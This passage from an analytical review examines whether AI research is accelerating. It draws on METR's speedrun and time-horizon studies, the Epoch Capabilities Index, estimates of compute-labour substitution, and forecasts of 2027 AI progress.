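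METR (2026) used the speedrun to compare agents with people more systematically. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents do better than people only below that budget. METR put the cost of a 1% speedup at about $2,500 in human labour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record.

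METR then gave each of six AI models a record-setting program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 for computing power and running the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the programs. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, although the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of that gain. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of work into the contest, so autonomous agents contributed little.

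The human cost is very uncertain, and the horizon depends heavily on it. Opus 4.8's horizon is $120 if a 1% speedup costs people $1,000, and $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. The starting program also included some improvements that AI had already found, which left fewer for the agents to find. METR didn't test agents and people working together, though they might achieve more that way than either would alone.

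The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the test also left out newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as wasting less effort on dead ends, which would lengthen its expenditure horizon. The results therefore describe the limits of agents in the first half of 2026, and newer models may already do better.

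The speedrun data are also some evidence against the claim that ideas keep getting harder to find. As training time fell from three minutes to about one and a half, the human effort behind each 1% speedup stayed roughly constant, which would put β close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The earliest records cost only about $200 per 1% speedup, mostly because contestants borrowed known techniques, and the cost rose about twelvefold once they had to invent their own. Contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate.

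### A shortage of experiments

Adding AI systems to do research will achieve little if they have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. How much this slows progress depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, adding more of one input doesn't help without more of the other. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one input can replace the other. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory estimates for AI companies. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, and −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted only experiments near the scale of the largest models.

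The table shows what happens if AI multiplies research labour 100-fold while the number of chips stays fixed. It assumes labour starts with a third of the weight in research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI. The value of 0.61 comes from an economic model of automation, not from data on AI laboratories.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort from 100 times the labour |
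|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.61 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 4.6-fold |
| 2.58 | 20-fold |

If the parameter is 0.61, even unlimited labour could not raise effort more than 1.9-fold, whereas at 2.58 a laboratory could keep gaining from more AI researchers for a long time. The published evidence can't rule out either value, so forecasts of self-sustaining acceleration depend heavily on a parameter that nobody has measured well.

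The two speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. In most runs, the agents spent 70% to 90% of their budgets on experiments. METR attributes this to its setup, which gave the agents constant access to 32 powerful chips. But if agents generally make up for weaker judgement by testing more ideas, replacing people with agents would make the shortage of compute worse. The speedrun can't show how serious that would be for the largest models, since each of its training runs takes less than two minutes.

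Revenue from better AI could pay for more chips. When Cunningham and colleagues include this in their model, the strengths of the feedback loops add together. A research loop with a product of 0.56 would then need only another 0.44 from the revenue loops to reach a total of 1. The revenue loops are slower because developers must first win customers and build data centres. The strengths of most of these loops have not been measured.

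### Improvements that don't carry over

Some algorithmic gains grow with scale, and *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* compares them to dark energy. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could not keep making these gains. If only the scale-independent progress of 0.09 a year continued, Tadepalli's return for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1. That is a pessimistic extreme, since researchers would probably turn to methods that suit a fixed scale.

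The 15% threshold has the same weakness, because Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in training compute. If algorithms raise it only half as much, the research gain needed per ECI point doubles to 31%.

AI may also improve some parts of development much faster than others. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, half for a step that AI can optimise and half for a step that it can't. Making the first step ten times cheaper reduces the total to $55 million, and even making it free reduces it only to $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. It ends when the second step accounts for nearly all the cost, unless AI learns to improve that step too.

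Faster progress in AI research would not necessarily spread to other work. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities whose results a program can check quickly, such as optimising code, than in broad abilities that matter across the economy. Doubling times measured on programming tasks could then keep getting shorter while progress remained slow in work that is harder to check.

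## What the capability measures show so far

A capability trend depends on how fast inputs grew and how hard new ideas were to find. Research effort and training compute have both grown several-fold a year. If inputs grow steadily, the growth equation allows three regimes.

- **Ideas outrun effort.** The technology has been improving faster than research effort can sustain, as the fitted model suggests for the Stockfish chess engine. Doubling times lengthen even though effort keeps growing at the same rate.
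- **Effort keeps pace.** Growing effort offsets the growing difficulty. Doubling times stay constant, and lengthen only after growth in inputs slows.
- **AI labour adds speed.** AI systems contribute so much research that doubling times shorten, although the numbers of people and chips grow no faster than before.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the three regimes produce a line that flattens, stays straight or steepens.

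In any of these regimes, a temporary gain can make the trend misleading. Suppose the index normally rises eight points a year, and a new training method adds ten extra points spread over two years. The index would rise 13 points a year for those two years, then eight points a year again. Anyone who measured it only during those two years would see a fast, steady trend.

### METR's time horizons

METR (2026) re-estimated its whole series in January, using more tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts.

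| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in the time horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models, so it is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI found a smaller change, a 40% rise in the horizon's growth rate in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of 196 days to 140. Later readings of about four months, such as the one Newsroom America reports, are also closer to 131 days than to 89. They come from different dates and methods, so their difference from the 89-day figure isn't evidence of a slowdown.

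METR's doubling times seem fairly robust to errors in human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and one type of error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend without changing the doubling time.

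ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the human times recorded for those tasks are too short, which would understate the horizons of the best models. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR's figure.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

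In METR's January figures, horizons grew faster after they had left the easy range, so this probably does not explain the speed-up after 2023. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025, a doubling every 5.7 months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. These rates come from only three models, which is a small sample.

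The old task suite can't show how capabilities have changed since early 2026. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. With so few long tasks, a model's estimated horizon depends mainly on the shape of the fitted curve.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Nobody has timed people on the longest new tasks, so a doubling time based on those tasks would depend partly on how accurately METR estimates the time a person would need.

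### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI reports that the record ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after. At 6.5 points for each *e*-fold increase in effective compute, this means the doubling time of effective compute fell from about seven months to under four.

The size of the change is uncertain. Eight points a year corresponds to 3.4-fold annual growth in effective compute, but training compute alone was growing at least fourfold, which would leave no growth to attribute to better algorithms. Either the conversion doesn't hold for those years or the early scores are inaccurate. Epoch AI advises caution with its estimates from before 2023.

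Since then, the pace has been steady. In Epoch AI's data, the record score was 136.6 in September 2024, 150.0 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, a rise of just under 15 points a year in both intervals. A straight line fitted to all the record-setting models rises 14 points a year.

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, when the trend line stood at about 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it still shared the top spot with Claude Opus 5.5 in October, followed by Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. By November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index.

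The index is slow to show a change of pace. The trend projects a record of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from 165 to 174. Even if progress had stopped at 167 in September, a new model with that score wouldn't fall below the trend's 90% range until late January 2027.

Doubling times have not yet lengthened in either series. This is evidence against the first regime, in which progress slows even while inputs keep growing, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if input growth slowed.

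### Steady inputs and the 2024 speed-up

Because effort kept growing, the steady ECI trend since 2024 fits both steeply and gently diminishing returns.

A recent slowdown in inputs would also be hard to detect. In the earlier example with λ and β both at 1, halving the growth rate of research effort reduced the first year's gain in efficiency from threefold to 2.5-fold. That difference is about one point on the ECI, while Epoch AI's 90% range is almost ten points wide.

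But growing inputs don't explain why progress sped up in 2024. There is no sign that compute growth sped up to match, so something else must have improved.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for a break in trend and found one in the ECI and some of the others. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for the cause. OpenAI released its first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, a month before the break Epoch AI estimates in the METR series. The ECI's break fits less well because it came five months before their release, but its date is estimated from a few record-setting models and could easily be wrong by several months.

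If reasoning had caused only a one-time jump in the ECI, growth would then have returned to its old pace, which Epoch AI puts at six points a year for models that don't reason. At that pace, starting from o1-mini's score, the record would have reached about 147 by June 2026. It reached 162.5, which rules out a single jump.

The capability measures don't rule out a gain spread over the several years in which developers scale up reinforcement learning. With such a gain, the trend would stay straight for most of that period and bend only near the end.

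If this explanation is right, progress should also be uneven, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. METR's November update fits this prediction. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tests on ordinary work are similarly mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. This is evidence about the models' level of ability, not its rate of growth, since models could improve quickly at such work and still fall short.

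Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* comes closer to measuring growth. It finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If this continues, doubling times for practical research work are longer than the benchmarks suggest. But four months of data from one company can't show that doubling times have lengthened. That would require an earlier growth rate for the same kind of work.

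### AI labour offsetting harder ideas

A more optimistic reading is that ideas have become harder to find, but AI researchers are already compensating for this. That can't explain the original speed-up, because as of early 2025 studies had not yet established that AI made engineers faster, but it could explain why the pace hasn't fallen since.

The best evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. It used Anthropic's own capability index, which combines several tests. Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method widen the range.

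METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the main cause of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, it also concluded that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for that judgement. Thomas points out that methods, data and the organisation of research can all change at once.

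Anthropic's progress could have sped up even if the industry's record score kept rising at a steady rate. On Epoch AI's index, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. Over the second period, the company went from three points behind the record to holding it, so some of its faster progress was catching up with rivals.

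Much of the rest came from one release. From September 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points a year. Claude Fable 5 then added almost five points in under two weeks. Zvi accepts that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise unchanged progress, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. METR's data included three of these that were better than any public model, but outsiders can't check their scores.

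If AI labour were speeding up progress across the industry, the capability trend for public models should eventually steepen. So far it has stayed straight, perhaps because the effect is recent, because companies are holding back their best models, or because AI labour is only just offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Forecasts for 2027

Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027, mainly because reinforcement learning will by then use too much compute to keep scaling up cheaply. Some people who follow METR's trend expect a slower pace for the same reason. The forecast from Whitfill and colleagues depends instead on slower growth in compute.

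Zvi expects faster progress. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR reported no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks, which matters most for judging whether such an extrapolation is reasonable. The size of the speed-up surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for 2026.

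Revenue could also speed up progress by paying for more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rises with Anthropic's share, even if neither company's growth accelerates. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up that pace once it earns most of the revenue.

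The ECI would reveal a large acceleration sooner than a moderate slowdown. If compute's contribution to progress halved, as Ord expects, the index might rise about 10 points a year instead of 14. If that slowdown started in January 2027, the index would take about 16 months to fall outside Epoch AI's 90% range. If progress across the whole frontier doubled its pace, the index would leave the range in about seven months.

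### Three regimes compared

The cost of frontier gains also offers a way to compare the regimes, since it should rise fastest if ideas are getting harder to find faster than research effort is growing. The cost of running record-setting models rose steeply between 2024 and 2025, but the 2026 figures are more mixed. The Decoder described Claude Fable 5 as costing twice as much for 5.7% more performance, while Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra cost only about 15% more per programming task than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored seven points higher. On a broader set of tests, Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost.

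These are the prices customers pay, and they leave out most of what developers spend on research and training. In the table, "budgets" means that larger spending.

| Observation | If ideas outrun effort | If effort keeps pace | If AI labour adds speed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input growth | Steady growth isn't enough | Must continue at the same rate | People and chips need not grow faster | Effort grew about 3.2-fold a year at OpenAI, and use of AI labour is rising quickly |
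| Algorithmic growth | Slows | Stays steady | Speeds up | Central estimates range from 1.5- to tenfold a year, too wide to reveal a change |
| Capability growth | Doubling times lengthen | Doubling times stay constant | Doubling times shorten | Faster since 2024, then steady on the public ECI; faster again at Anthropic since October 2025 |
| Cost of frontier gains | Rises faster than budgets | Rises in step with budgets | Rises more slowly than budgets | Running costs of record models rose steeply in 2024–2025, with mixed results in 2026 |
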